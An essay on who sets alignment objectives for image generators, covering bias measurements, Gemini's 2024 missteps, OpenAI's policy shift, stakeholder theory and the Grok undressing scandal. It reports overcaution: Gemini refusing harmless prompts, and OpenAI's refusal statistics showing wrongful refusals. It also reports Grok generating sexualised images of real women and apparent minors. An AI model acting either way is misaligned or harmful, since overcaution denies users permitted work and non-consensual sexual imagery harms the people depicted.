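# Stakeholder engagement in setting alignment objectives for image generators

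## What is an image generator aligned to, and who decides it today?

An image generator, or text-to-image model, is a program that produces a picture from a written request, called a prompt. Developers train a neural network on a very large number of pictures paired with text. Some generators, called diffusion models, start from random noise and remove it step by step. Others, such as the one OpenAI added to ChatGPT in March 2025, build the picture piece by piece, much as a language model builds a sentence.

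In both designs the prompt fixes only part of the picture. "A doctor" leaves open the doctor's sex, age, skin colour, build, clothes and country, but the picture has to show a particular person. What the generator fills in is its default. Developers choose some defaults, and others come from the training pictures without anyone choosing them. But a developer that has seen a default and ships the product anyway has decided to keep it. That decision can affect a great many pictures. OpenAI counts more than three billion a week from its image models, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Images 2.5 With Sharper Pictures And Faster Editing* (2026).

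OpenAI measured its image generators' defaults in *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), its safety report for the March 2025 launch of GPT-4o's image generator. It used prompts that name a person and little else ("a happy person", "a doctor") and classified the people in the results. When the prompt asked for one individual, the older model, DALL·E 3, drew men 86% of the time and people the classifier counted as white 90% of the time. For the GPT-4o generator, those figures were 79% and 67%. The share of Black individuals in DALL·E 3's images rounded to zero, as did the share of people in the darkest of four skin-tone bands for both models. Such defaults can cause what researchers call representational harm, which is the harm of depicting a group falsely, demeaningly or not at all.

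An image generator's alignment objective is the standard its developer tries to make it meet. This can be a written rule, a score, a set of examples or a refusal policy, and a single product can contain all four.

### Where an objective gets in

An image generator is shaped first by its training pictures, and the developer's staff choose the sources and set the filters. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, which covers its current model, lists public internet material, material from partner companies, and material that users, trainers and researchers supply. Filters then reduce personal information and sexual or otherwise harmful content. Outsiders can read that description but cannot inspect the pictures, the filter settings or what the filters removed. They need to know what was removed to understand the generator's defaults, because a filter that removes too many pictures of some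 group changes how often that group appears in the default output, even if nobody wrote a rule about it.

The developer then tunes the trained model with selected examples or with ratings, in which raters say which of several images they prefer (a later section explains how such preferences change a model). The developer recruits the raters, writes their instructions and decides how much their ratings count. Neither the GPT-4o addendum nor the Images 2.5 card states who rated images or what instructions they were given. In the addendum, OpenAI promises to add "more diverse examples" to the tuning mixture but gives no further detail.

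Another model may then rewrite the prompt before the generator receives it. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* described in 2023 how ChatGPT rewrote users' prompts, partly to improve the pictures and partly to keep requests within the rules, for instance by deleting public figures' names. Rewriting is an easy way to set a default, because it can turn "a doctor" into "a female doctor in her fifties" without any retraining. The developer writes the rewriter's instructions, and a user who receives only the picture cannot tell whether the doctor is a woman because of those instructions or because of the generator's training.

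Refusal rules determine which requests get no picture. The developer writes them, and classifiers or a chat model apply them. Stricter rules prevent more harmful images but also block more permitted requests, as the GPT-4o addendum shows. OpenAI hired outside red teamers, people who deliberately search for prompts that make a model produce harmful output, and turned their attempts into an automated test. With filters alone, the system avoided breaking policy 95.5% of the time and wrongly refused 5.9% of permitted requests. When the chat model could also refuse, avoidance rose to 97.1% and wrongful refusals rose to 14.4%. For violent, abusive or hateful imagery, wrongful refusals reached about one permitted request in five. These prompts were chosen to be difficult, and on prompts resembling ordinary use the system wrongly refused fewer than one in a hundred. Someone at OpenAI decided that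 the added protection justified the additional wrongful refusals, but the company has not shared the reasoning with outsiders.

Output filters check the finished picture. OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 reports on 3,112 pictures made from prompts that the company's staff designed to break the rules. An automated grader, taking the consensus of ten judgments, found that 685 of them violated policy. The check on images caught 598 of those, the check on prompts caught another 60, and 27 got past both. Because the grader and the filters both apply OpenAI's policy, the 27 are misses by OpenAI's own standard, and the count doesn't measure how many pictures the people in them would object to. Google Cloud publishes the names of its filter categories, among them "violence", "vulgar" and "celebrity or child", but outsiders can't tell from the names which pictures each filter blocks.

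Usage policies, which the developer also writes, bind the user rather than the model. They are the easiest layer to see because users need to know which rules they can be suspended for breaking. But they don't include every rule. In a note under the Images 2.5 results, OpenAI lists "religious figures" and "religious satire" among the categories its safeguards should protect against, yet its *Usage policies* (2026) contain no rule about religious images. Someone who wanted to argue for religious satire would have to know to look in the note.

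Finally, evaluation metrics also imply an objective. For gender and race, OpenAI used Shannon entropy, which measures how evenly results are spread across categories. The entropy is the sum of −*p* log *p* over all categories, where *p* is the share of pictures in each category. Dividing it by the logarithm of the number of categories gives a scale from 0 (everyone falls into one category) to 1 (all categories have equal shares). The GPT-4o generator scored 0.27 for gender on prompts for individuals, compared with 0.17 for DALL·E 3.

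A pooled split of 79% men to 21% women would score about 0.74 on that scale. The gap probably arises because OpenAI scored each prompt separately and averaged the scores, with many prompts producing almost all men and a few producing almost all women. OpenAI also found that twenty attempts produced only one gender for 54% of the prompts, which is consistent with this explanation.

OpenAI writes in the addendum that its data do not imply a single "correct" balance of gender or race, but it also names higher entropy as a key measure of progress on gender. The highest possible entropy would mean equal shares, or one seventh for each of the seven racial categories in the test, and few places have such a mix. The company expects its models to land at neither extreme and eventually wants defaults that suit each user's location, but it has not yet stated a target.

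### Gemini, February 2024

At the start of February 2024, Google added image generation to its chatbot, Gemini, using a model called Imagen 2. Three weeks later it stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people, because it had chosen a direction for the images without accounting for exceptions.

In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Google senior vice president Raghavan (2024) gives the fullest account of what the company had wanted. Google had tuned the feature to avoid the failings of earlier generators, such as violent or sexually explicit images and depictions of real people, and to show a range of people. Raghavan reasoned that Gemini has users worldwide, and that someone who asks for football players probably does not want players of only one ethnicity. But a request for "a white veterinarian with a dog", or for people in a particular historical setting, should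 produce exactly that.

Gizmodo's *Google says it got it wrong over its AI imagery* (2024) reported that Gemini produced images of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and apparently refused to show white people at all. The pictures spread quickly. Google suspended the generation of images of people on a Thursday, according to Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'*, and Raghavan's explanation followed the next day, 23 February.

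He gave two causes. The Vikings appeared because the tuning to show a range of people failed to account for cases that clearly should not show a range. The refusals happened because the model had, over time, become far more cautious than Google intended and started to treat harmless prompts as sensitive.

On this account, the objective was sound but lacked exceptions. Raghavan did not withdraw the goal of showing a range of people. He also did not say who had set it, whether anyone outside Google had advised on it, or whether "tuned" meant retraining the model or adding words to people's prompts. The measure was meant to prevent one representational harm, leaving groups out, but it caused another by depicting them falsely. In the worst case, it showed members of a persecuted group in their persecutors' uniform.

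Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called the responses "completely unacceptable" in a note to staff seen by NPR (Michigan Public, 2024). He promised structural changes, updated product guidelines, better launch processes, and more evaluation and red teaming, all of which are internal to the company. The public's contribution had been to complain, and Raghavan thanked people for doing so.

### GPT-4o, March 2025

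When OpenAI launched GPT-4o image generation thirteen months later, its tests included one for "ahistorical and unrealistic bias". The software developer Simon Willison thought Gemini's missteps had inspired it (Willison, in *Introducing 4o Image Generation*), which seems likely. OpenAI used prompts such as "the founding fathers", for which it expected no demographic variation, and counted how often the pictures matched that expectation. The new generator scored 97% and DALL·E 3 scored 92%. OpenAI also treated a uniform result as correct for the prompt "a stereotypical Indian person", though people in India might have had views on whether it was. If a user explicitly asks for something ahistorical, OpenAI wants the model to supply it.

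The larger change concerned refusals. In a personal post that week, *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, Joanne Jang, who led model behaviour at OpenAI, described a move from blanket refusals in sensitive areas to a narrower effort to prevent real-world harm (Jang, 2025). She argued that employees of AI labs should not be the arbiters of what people may create, and that after every launch users find purposes the staff had not thought of. In her view, broad bans feel safe, but under them small everyday pleasures, such as a good meme, have to be justified against imagined worst cases. She added that companies seldom consider the value lost to their bans, because nobody sees the pictures that people did not make.

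OpenAI had tried to stop its DALL·E models from generating any image of a public figure. Jang said it would now allow images of adult public figures, subject to its rules on things such as violence, hate and sexual content, and would keep a list for anyone who wanted to opt out. She argued that OpenAI should not decide who is "important enough" for protection. But the policy treats people who haven't opted out as having consented, which is a contestable idea of consent.

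The staff had asked themselves whether their discomfort with "offensive" edits reflected likely harm or only their own taste. The model had earlier refused requests to make a person in a photograph heavier or to make someone's eyes look more Asian. Jang saw that these refusals implied something was wrong with being heavy or looking Asian. This is the best example in her post because it shows a refusal causing representational harm.

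Swastikas and other hate symbols became permissible in educational or cultural settings, but under the addendum the picture must not clearly praise or endorse an extremist agenda. Jang conceded that the technical means of telling permitted uses from endorsements were still in development.

For minors, by contrast, OpenAI chose the stricter option each time. At launch it barred edits to uploaded photographs of children, and it tuned its child-detection classifier to label doubtful cases as children. On the company's own test set, the classifier detected 97% of the photorealistic children, but about a fifth of the images it labelled as children showed something else. OpenAI openly accepted that some young-looking adults would therefore be unable to edit their own pictures.

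OpenAI does attribute one rule in the addendum to an outside group's concerns. It cites concern among artists as its reason for refusing pictures in the style of a living artist. The Decoder reported in *OpenAI outlines new image generation rules for ChatGPT* that studio styles were still available, at a time when users were posting huge numbers of Studio Ghibli imitations online.

The Decoder also suspected that competition and politics had contributed to the shift, since xAI's Grok 3 placed almost no limits on images and AI companies faced political pressure in the US to be "less woke". The outlet had no inside source for this, and Jang may have meant what she wrote even if OpenAI was under commercial pressure. But if lab employees should not be arbiters, someone else has to be. Even under the more permissive rules, lab employees still decided in March 2025 what counted as real-world harm,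 which symbols needed context and who had to opt out of what. Jang asked readers to keep sending feedback, and one replied under the post that OpenAI had promised him answers about its video generator in December and had never sent them.

### The rules in force in autumn 2026

OpenAI's newest usage policies take effect on 20 November 2026. They forbid non-consensual intimate content, the sexualisation of anyone under 18, political campaigning, and the use of a person's likeness without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity". OpenAI has committed to updating the rules as it learns how people use its systems. Users can appeal against enforcement decisions, but this right does not give anyone a part in writing the rules.

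OpenAI discloses more about how it writes the Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave. Any employee may propose a change, and a group from several departments approves the final text, according to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). OpenAI also credits public feedback with many changes, and a later section examines its attempts to collect that feedback. The Images 2.5 card does not mention any public role in setting the image rules.

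Google's *Policy guidelines for the Gemini app* list outputs that Gemini should avoid, starting with threats to child safety and instructions for self-harm. Google says the guidelines draw on expertise gained through research, user feedback and "expert consultation" across its products. It does not name the experts or describe their advice in the opening statement.

xAI now publishes its acceptable use policy under the name SpaceXSI (2026). It aims to maximise users' control within the law and expects the rules to change with "what we learn over time". ConductAtlas, a service that tracks platform policies, quotes a clause in it against "undressing or nudifying real persons". In January 2026, after widespread criticism, the company had blocked Grok from editing real people into revealing clothing, as reported in Bloomberg Government's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real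 People* (2026). People who find such images of themselves can report them through a procedure set out in xAI's *Reporting non-consensual intimate content*. By then the picture exists.

The *Content Policy* of Luma AI, a smaller developer, bars sexualised images of any real person without that person's "explicit, freely given, and documented consent". This lets people veto such images of themselves in advance, but it gives them no say over how the generator draws, for example, a doctor.

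Across these companies, outsiders take part mostly as users who send feedback, people who complain or appeal, and experts the company picks. Red teamers work more closely with the product than any of these groups, but OpenAI's red teamers tested whether the system followed a policy that OpenAI had already written.

### Objective, author, performance

Arguments about image generators often conflate what the objective is, who chose it, and whether the model meets it. Raghavan's post on the Gemini affair, for example, dealt almost entirely with whether the model met its objective, explaining that Google had wanted a sensible range of people and the model had overshot. It did not answer critics who thought the range itself was wrong, or that Google had no business setting one for the whole world. Tuning the model better would not have addressed those objections either.

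Developers publish the most about performance. OpenAI reports that its larger Images 2.5 model showed the user a forbidden picture in 1.09% of adversarial tests, compared with 1.64% for Images 2.0, a difference that is not statistically significant. Such figures don't measure whether the right things are forbidden. Part of the objective is public, in usage policies and system cards, and the rest has to be inferred from what the model draws and refuses. The image documents contain the least about who chose the objective and on whose advice.

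The separation matters just as much to anyone who wants to open the process to more people. A developer could take its rules from a fair and well-informed public and still release a model that ignores them. OpenAI admits that its production models do not yet fully follow its own Model Spec, even though the people who write the rules and the people who train the models work for the same company.

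## Who should have a say?

If an editor at a London textbook publisher asks an image generator for "a blind teacher in a Kenyan classroom", the generator's defaults determine details such as what lies on the desk, how well equipped the school is, and whether the teacher is teaching or receiving help. The developer's employees are currently responsible for these defaults, but many other people could claim a say in them, on quite different grounds.

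*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), a study of AI systems that carry out tasks for a user, identifies four parties to alignment: the AI system, its user, its developer and society. On this account, a system is misaligned if it disproportionately favours one party at another's expense, such as the developer at the user's. For image generators, "society" is too broad a category because it groups together people who know different things and stand to lose different things, such as a blind teacher in Kisumu, the photographer who once took her picture and an official in Kenya's education ministry.

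### Seven groups and one prompt

End users know what a picture is for. An editor may want a calm scene for a chapter about schools, while a charity could type the same words to raise money, and a cartoonist could type them to be unkind. Users who get a useless or embarrassing picture can look at it and throw it away, but they may not know when a picture is wrong. For example, a sighted editor could easily publish a picture of a braille device that nobody could read with.

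People shown in generated images may never use the generator and cannot reject an image before others see it, but they know how such images affect them. Researchers at Microsoft Research and elsewhere worked with a Kenyan organisation of people with vision impairments for *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026). The community wanted braille displays drawn correctly. It also wanted to see blind students getting an education and a career, because a common misconception in Kenya is that educating blind children matters little when they have few job prospects. Someone who scored the images only for realism would miss this second preference.

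The people depicted also know which details an image can vary and which it must get right. For *AI's Regimes of Representation* (2023), Qadri, Shelby and colleagues showed images from four generators of the time to 36 people with knowledge of Pakistan, India or Bangladesh, using prompts based on the participants' own suggestions. The participants thought many different pictures of "a South Asian family" could be accurate, but they expected a famous building such as the Badshahi Mosque to look like itself. They objected to pictures that failed to show the subject, defaulted to a dominant culture or repeated stereotypes.

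Photographers and other artists made many of the pictures that image generators learn from. A photographer who has worked in Kenyan schools, for example, knows what the classrooms look like and how much of a photograph is staged. Artists also risk losing commissions to a product that their own work helped build, because an editor who now generates an image might once have paid for a photograph.

Developers use phrases such as "expert consultation" without distinguishing between two kinds of expert. A specialist in braille or Kenyan schooling knows facts about the scene, while an ethicist knows arguments about how to treat people. The ethicist might notice that a default showing disabled people as "inspiring" treats the teacher in the image as a lesson for everyone else, even if the staff all like the picture. Both experts risk their reputations if a company cites their advice in support of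 a product they would not defend.

Policymakers know which rules they can enforce and what other interests those rules would affect. If they pass a bad law, they may lose office, and the public has to live with that law.

Raters judge many generated images, so they see how a generator tends to fail. They also have latitude in deciding which output is better, which *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025), a study of text models, calls "alignment discretion". The study argues that current methods leave too much of this discretion unscrutinised. Image raters probably have at least as much discretion as text raters, because choosing the better picture involves judging beauty, accuracy and respect. A rater may never have met a blind teacher or been to Kenya, and *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* warns that raters' preferences can shape how a model treats people unlike them. Raters also risk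 exposure to disturbing material. In the Kenyan project, the researchers removed images with deformed bodies before the community's rater saw them.

The developer knows what a change would cost and what else it would alter. Tuning a generator to show disabled people as confident professionals might spoil a picture of a hospital patient, much as Google's tuning of Gemini to show a range of people spoiled its pictures of Vikings. The developer also has interests of its own, since it risks lawsuits, bad press and lost customers. The philosophers Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling, who have both worked for Google, identify a form of misalignment in which AI systems serve the developer at the user's expense. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) reports their observation that standard descriptions of the alignment problem have tended to leave it out.

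### Whom managers notice

No developer can consult everyone, so its managers choose whom to listen to. *Toward a theory of stakeholder identification and salience* (Mitchell, Agle and Wood, 1997) offers a model of how managers make this choice in companies generally. A stakeholder's salience, the priority managers give its claims when claims compete, depends on its power, legitimacy and urgency. A stakeholder has power if it can make the company do something it otherwise would not, legitimacy if its claim seems proper, and urgency if its claim is pressing and matters a great deal to it. The model predicts low salience for a stakeholder with one of these attributes, moderate for two and high for all three.

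The model fits the Gemini affair well. The complaints were urgent, publicity gave users power over Google, and Google accepted that they had a point. Blind teachers in Kenya also have a legitimate and arguably urgent claim, but they have no obvious way to make a company in California act, so their salience is moderate at best. They could raise it by gaining power through an ally, such as a newspaper or a regulator, but this would not make their claim more legitimate.

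The salience model describes who counts in the eyes of managers, so it doesn't establish whom a developer ought to listen to, although the paper's subtitle, "Defining the Principle of Who and What Really Counts", sounds like advice. Even legitimacy, in this model, depends on how a claim looks to people, not on whether it is sound. A developer that used salience to choose whom to consult would hear least from the people with the fewest other ways to defend themselves.

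### Being affected

A good reason for giving a group a say should still hold if the group has no power. The most popular candidate is the all-affected principle, which holds that everyone affected by a decision should have a part in making it. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, examine the arguments for letting affected people, rather than experts on norms, decide how to align AI.

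One argument for participation is that people know what is good for them, or at least know it better than experts do. The Kenyan organisation's point about careers illustrates this. Steingrüber and Baum reply that people sometimes seem to vote against their own interests, and that defenders of participation need to show that experts could not get the same benefit some other way. In the Kenyan case, for example, an expert could ask the organisation.

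Another argument concerns coercion. When a generator refuses a request, the people who wrote its rules impose their values on the user, but Steingrüber and Baum think this is coercion only if the user can't easily go elsewhere. They compare it to a supermarket that sells only vegan food, which coerces nobody as long as there are other shops. An editor whose request is refused can try another generator or hire a photographer, so the user's complaint is fairly weak as long as the market contains generators with different rules.

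The teacher's position is different, because switching generators would not affect the pictures that other people make of her. Those pictures don't directly stop her from doing anything, so her complaint isn't about coercion. Her claim rests on harm, because the pictures may affect how parents, employers and pupils treat her. The people least able to walk away therefore need a different argument from the one that Steingrüber and Baum examine most closely.

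This kind of harm reaches many people, and the all-affected principle sets no limit on how many of them should have a say. The editor's picture affects blind teachers in Kenya, and probably also their pupils, sighted teachers, parents deciding whether to send a blind child to school, and blind people in other countries whom readers will judge by it. A default that applies to every such picture affects more people still. Counting all of them would give nearly everyone on earth a say in nearly every default. It would be more practical to count only people who are seriously affected, but somebody would have to decide what is serious before the consultation begins, and that person would already have made much of the decision. Political theorists call this the boundary problem.

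The principle also doesn't specify how much say each person should have. *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims*, the abstract of a talk that draws on the philosopher John Broome, suggests that fairness means respecting claims in proportion to their strength. This would rank the blind teacher's claim well above that of a reader who merely finds the picture ugly, but someone would still have to measure the strength of each claim.

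### Having contributed work

Artists and photographers can say that the generator would not exist without their work. That is a strong reason to pay them, credit them or let them withdraw their pictures (a later section covers their legal rights), but a much weaker reason to let them decide how it depicts a blind teacher. A photographer with ten thousand pictures in the training data may know nothing about blindness, and the number of pictures does not entitle them to a proportionate say in that decision.

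Giving people a say based on contribution also favours those from places that are already well photographed. If the training data included few pictures of Kenyan classrooms, few people who know those classrooms would qualify for a say, so the shortage that caused the bad default would also exclude the people best able to correct it. It is also unclear who counts as a contributor, since the teacher in the photograph and the raters contributed something too.

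### Holding a public mandate

Unlike a company or a panel of ethicists, an elected government can claim to act for its public. Kenya's government has a strong claim to decide what Kenyan schoolbooks show. Its claim is weaker when a Londoner uses an American product to make a picture of a Kenyan teacher for British readers, but the British and American governments have no special knowledge of Kenyan teachers.

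*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) gives several reasons why national principles of justice are not enough for AI. Governing a territory doesn't give anyone the right to decide how people there use AI, since some oppressive practices have wide support. Even decent societies have principles that conflict with one another's. A global technology may also be hard to divide by country.

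Majorities can also be wrong about minorities. Defenders of voting sometimes appeal to Condorcet's jury theorem, which assumes that each voter, judging independently, has the same probability *p* of choosing the correct option. If *p* is above one half, the probability that the majority is correct approaches 1 as the number of voters grows. A majority of 101 voters is right about 98% of the time when *p* is 0.6, but only about 2% of the time when *p* is 0.4. If most voters shared the misconception about blind people's careers, a larger electorate would be more likely to get the picture wrong. Steingrüber and Baum add that real voters rarely judge independently, and that the theorem assumes there is a correct answer, whereas many people propose a vote because they have doubts about moral truth.

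International agreement would avoid the problem of borders, but little exists yet. Gabriel cites a 2019 review of 84 AI ethics documents, which found that the largest share came from private companies and that Africa was among the under-represented regions. He thinks human rights have a better claim to worldwide support. Human rights rule some things out, but people agree mostly on the rights that forbid harm, and forbidding harm won't settle the teacher's case.

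### Having expertise

It makes little sense to vote on a factual question that some people have the expertise to answer. Someone who reads braille, for example, can say whether the braille display in an image of a teacher is usable. But that person has no special authority on whether the teacher should look prosperous. Ethicists claim to help with such questions, and philosophers disagree about whether they can.

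Bina, Bonicalzi and Croce describe the dispute over moral expertise in *Epistemic Authorities and Skilled Agents*. Some sceptics hold that there are no moral facts to be an expert on. Others think that nobody is better placed than anyone else to know them, or that ordinary people couldn't recognise a moral expert if they met one. People judge a doctor by track record, qualifications and standing among other doctors. Those tests only work if people roughly agree on what counts as success, and in ethics that is often what they disagree about.

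The case for moral expertise requires fewer assumptions than sceptics suppose. Bina and colleagues use a definition from the philosophers Peter Singer and Deane Wells, in which moral experts understand moral concepts and the main ethical theories, can argue soundly and spot bad arguments, inform themselves about the matter at hand, and have time to think. Such people should reach a well-founded conclusion more often than someone with none of these advantages, and the definition doesn't assume that any particular moral theory is true. A later account by Schaefer and Savulescu adds openness to changing one's mind, an understanding of other people's situations and the avoidance of bias.

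In a survey of more than 4,000 philosophers, also cited by Bina and colleagues, a large majority believed in moral expertise. Almost half thought that members of their own profession have both better analytical skills on moral matters and better knowledge of what is right in particular cases, and almost 40% credited them with only the better analytical skills.

Bina and colleagues argue that there is more than one kind of moral expert, since the people who reason well about morality and the people who behave well can be different people. A head teacher who has worked with blind colleagues for twenty years may immediately see a problem in a picture that an ethicist might miss, even if the teacher can't explain it with a theory. The head teacher therefore also has a claim to be consulted, and a developer that hires only philosophers has taken a side in an open dispute about what moral expertise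 is.

A more modest view is that experts should point out morally relevant considerations, which other people then accept or reject. The evidence seems to me to support this role, in which ethicists advise on the picture but have no authority to make the final decision.

### Fair principles among people who disagree

Gabriel's argument would limit the authority of even very good ethicists. He doubts that any existing moral theory captures the whole truth. Even if one did, and its discoverers were confident of it, they could not convince everyone by evidence and reason alone, because reasonable people hold different beliefs about value. The philosopher John Rawls called this "the fact of reasonable pluralism". Building the theory into a powerful technology would therefore mean imposing it on people who reject it, and Gabriel thinks this could become a form of domination. He concludes that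 the task is to find a fair way for people who will go on disagreeing to choose principles.

He considers several ways of doing so. One is to look for principles that people may already agree on for different reasons, as many do on human rights. Another is to ask what people would choose behind Rawls's "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own beliefs or their place in society. In the classroom case, someone who might turn out to be the editor, the photographer or the teacher would probably reject a default that makes blind people look helpless. They'd have more trouble deciding whether the teacher should hold a white cane, because they couldn't work out from behind the veil what blind teachers in Kenya do or how they want to appear.

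Gabriel developed the argument with Keeling in *A Matter of Principle?* (2025). They criticise two common targets for alignment, following human intentions and being "helpful, honest and harmless", because both offer too little guidance when several parties are involved and don't give due weight to the need to justify an AI system's operation to the people it affects. They argue that principles produced by a fair process can meet that need. On this view, even if the editor is happy with the picture, the developer should also be able to give the teacher a reason for it that she could accept without sharing the developer's morality.

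In reply, defenders of expertise such as Steingrüber and Baum point to decision rules designed for moral uncertainty, such as "maximise expected choiceworthiness". An expert using this rule weights each moral theory by how likely it is to be true, scores each option under each theory, and picks the option with the highest weighted total. The expert does not have to claim to know which theory is true. But Gabriel had already noted that, under proposals of this type, experts would still have to persuade people who weight the theories differently.

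Steingrüber and Baum identify two problems with the fair process. First, its rules, such as one vote each or open discussion, already contain moral assumptions that some people reject, so they need a justification that the process can't provide. Second, people who disagree deeply may agree on very little. For example, everyone might accept that an image generator should not mock blind teachers, but that would leave undecided nearly everything about how it should show them.

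I find Gabriel's argument against letting ethicists decide alone convincing. It is less helpful for deciding who should take part, so the boundary problem returns. Steingrüber and Baum favour hybrids in which, for example, the public supplies reasons and experts add missing ones or veto bad ones. They also warn against treating the collection of ratings as an answer to the question of who should have a say. Training on human feedback is a technique for putting norms into a model, and a developer can use it with norms chosen by anyone.

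For the Kenyan classroom, a sensible hybrid would divide the questions among the groups. Blind Kenyan teachers would say what a good default image shows, and people who know the equipment would correct it. An ethicist would raise objections, governments would set the outer limits, and the developer would report what it can build. The editor could still ask for something more specific. A later section covers how far each group decides and how far it only advises.

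### Who may speak for a group

All of this assumes that someone can say what blind Kenyan teachers want. In *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers*, one designated lead made that judgment for each of three disability communities. Each community first assembled a library of 400 real photographs, sorted by themes such as education and employment, with sub-themes such as "blind teachers." The lead then rated generated images from 1 to 5 for how well they represented the community. Each lead was to rate 300 images, produced from 100 prompts and three generators.

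The researchers deliberately chose a single rater. They argue that the leads had earned the authority to speak by building consensus among members beforehand, and that outsiders should respect the community's choice of representative. This gives the leads a stronger claim to speak for others than most raters have. The researchers also tested one lead's ratings for consistency and found them reasonably coherent. But the test compared those ratings only with each other, so the lead could still disagree with half the members.

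Members might disagree about this picture. An organisation that wants more blind people in work has good reason to prefer a confident teacher with a modern braille display. A teacher whose school can't afford one might call that picture flattering and false, and want the shortage shown. A third member might be tired of pictures in which blindness is the whole subject. They disagree about what pictures are for, and averaging their preferences would produce a classroom that none of the three wanted.

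The way a study selects participants can hide differences within a community. Qadri and colleagues received 219 responses to their call for participants and invited 52 people, of whom 36 took part. Seventeen of the 36 were academic researchers, and all had to know English. The team did not systematically recruit across caste, class or ethnic and linguistic identity, and they say their participants may largely reflect urban, upper-class South Asia. This matters especially because they criticize image generators for defaulting to dominant cultures, a fault that people from those cultures are the most likely to overlook.

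People can have several kinds of standing to speak for a group, and these often come apart. The members may have chosen a chairman who is sighted. A blind teacher invited by the developer shares the members' circumstances, but none of them chose her. If the developer does the inviting, it can also keep looking until it finds someone who approves of what it has already built. (Disability organisations have ways of dealing with this, which come up later with the workshops they have run.)

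Developers still have reason to consult imperfect representatives. If a developer waits for a perfectly representative blind Kenyan teacher, its own staff will keep deciding how its image generator depicts blind Kenyan teachers. The developer can instead ask a group's representative how they got the role, which members they consulted and what those members disagreed about. It can keep the answers with the ratings, because a score of 4 out of 5 doesn't show whether the members agreed about the picture.

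## Which limits come from consent and law?

People who disagree about how an image generator should depict a classroom can vote on it, and the losers have to live with a default they would not have chosen. A different kind of claim arises when a man saves a stranger's holiday photograph from a social network, uploads it to a generator and asks to see her without her clothes. He would like the picture, and she would hate it to exist. She wants nobody to make this picture of her, rather than a say in how the generator draws women.

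If a developer treated her objection as one more preference, each user who enjoys the picture could count as a gain of 1 and the harm to the woman as a loss of *w*. With *n* such users, the total is *n* − *w*, which is positive once *n* exceeds *w*. The developer could set *w* at a thousand or a million to reflect how badly the picture hurts her, but enough users would still outweigh her objection.

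In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), the philosopher Ronald Dworkin called rights "trumps", because someone who holds one can defeat even a policy that would make people in general better off. An alignment objective that respects rights therefore works in two stages. The developer first rules out every picture that would violate someone's right, then uses ratings, votes or expert advice to choose among the rest.

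The woman can waive her right, so she may ask for nude pictures of herself. Nobody else can waive it for her, not even a majority of women in a survey. But her right can conflict with other rights, such as freedom of expression, and somebody has to decide where it begins, for example whether it covers pictures of her in a bikini or only nude ones. Legislators usually settle such questions by voting. Their vote determines how much of her moral claim the law protects, but it can't show that she has no such claim.

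### Grok, winter 2025–26

In late 2025, users of the social network X could reply to someone's photograph and tell Grok, xAI's chatbot, to alter it, and Grok then posted the result publicly. Many users asked it to undress people.

Paul Bouchaud, a researcher at AI Forensics, studied images from 50,000 posts mentioning Grok, dated 25 December to 1 January. According to Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok*, 53% of the images contained people in "minimal attire". Of these, 81% showed people presenting as women and 2% showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger. The last figure is rough because a Google model estimated the ages.

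Most of that week fell before 31 December, when Elon Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. Requests to undress women and children then surged. Grok published at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days, according to estimates reported in The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok*. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that about 23,000 images sexualised children. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, treats all of these as child sexual abuse material, though a court might not classify every image that way.

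The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and reports child abuse imagery, was among those who objected, PoliticsHome reported in *Ofcom Launches Formal Investigation Into X Over Alleged Grok Sexualised Imagery* (2026). Musk replied that the UK government wanted an excuse for censorship.

X first restricted the feature on 8 January, limiting image requests on X to paying subscribers. Subscribers could still edit photographs without the consent of the people in them. A wider block on editing real people into revealing clothing followed about a week later. Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, called the block a "welcome development" but kept investigating, according to CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?*.

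Indonesia and Malaysia acted faster and more bluntly. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January, and its communications minister described non-consensual sexual deepfakes as a human rights violation. Malaysia blocked it a day later, after its regulator complained that X relied mainly on users to report abuse. Both countries restored access within about a month, after X promised safeguards.

Ofcom contacted X on 5 January, gave it four days to explain itself, and opened a formal investigation on 12 January. *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes* (Mann, 2026) lists the duties at issue, which include assessing risks before a significant change to the service, preventing people from seeing intimate images shared without consent, and removing illegal content quickly. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious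 cases of continuing non-compliance, it can ask a court to require payment providers to withdraw from the site or internet providers to block it.

These powers are large, but they don't apply to every version of the product. Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* explains that Ofcom cannot investigate the standalone Grok service for producing illegal images because the Online Safety Act does not cover that kind of generation. So the same request could fall inside or outside Ofcom's remit, depending on whether the user typed it on X or in a private chat.

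On 14 October 2026 Ofcom narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content and on complaints and reporting, according to Digital Policy Alert. It had also been investigating whether X was keeping children away from pornography. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* says the narrower focus is meant to progress the case in good time. If Ofcom finds reasonable grounds to think X broke the law, it will issue a provisional notice, and X can respond before the final decision.

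The European Commission opened its own proceedings in late January under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. According to Nairametrics' *EU launches new investigation into X over sexual deepfakes* (2026), it is examining whether X assessed and reduced the risks of building Grok into the network, and whether X sent the Commission a special risk report before launching the features. Vergnolle found that none of X's three published annual risk reports assessed Grok. One report rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". She also cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. The Commission had not reached a decision when she wrote on 3 December.

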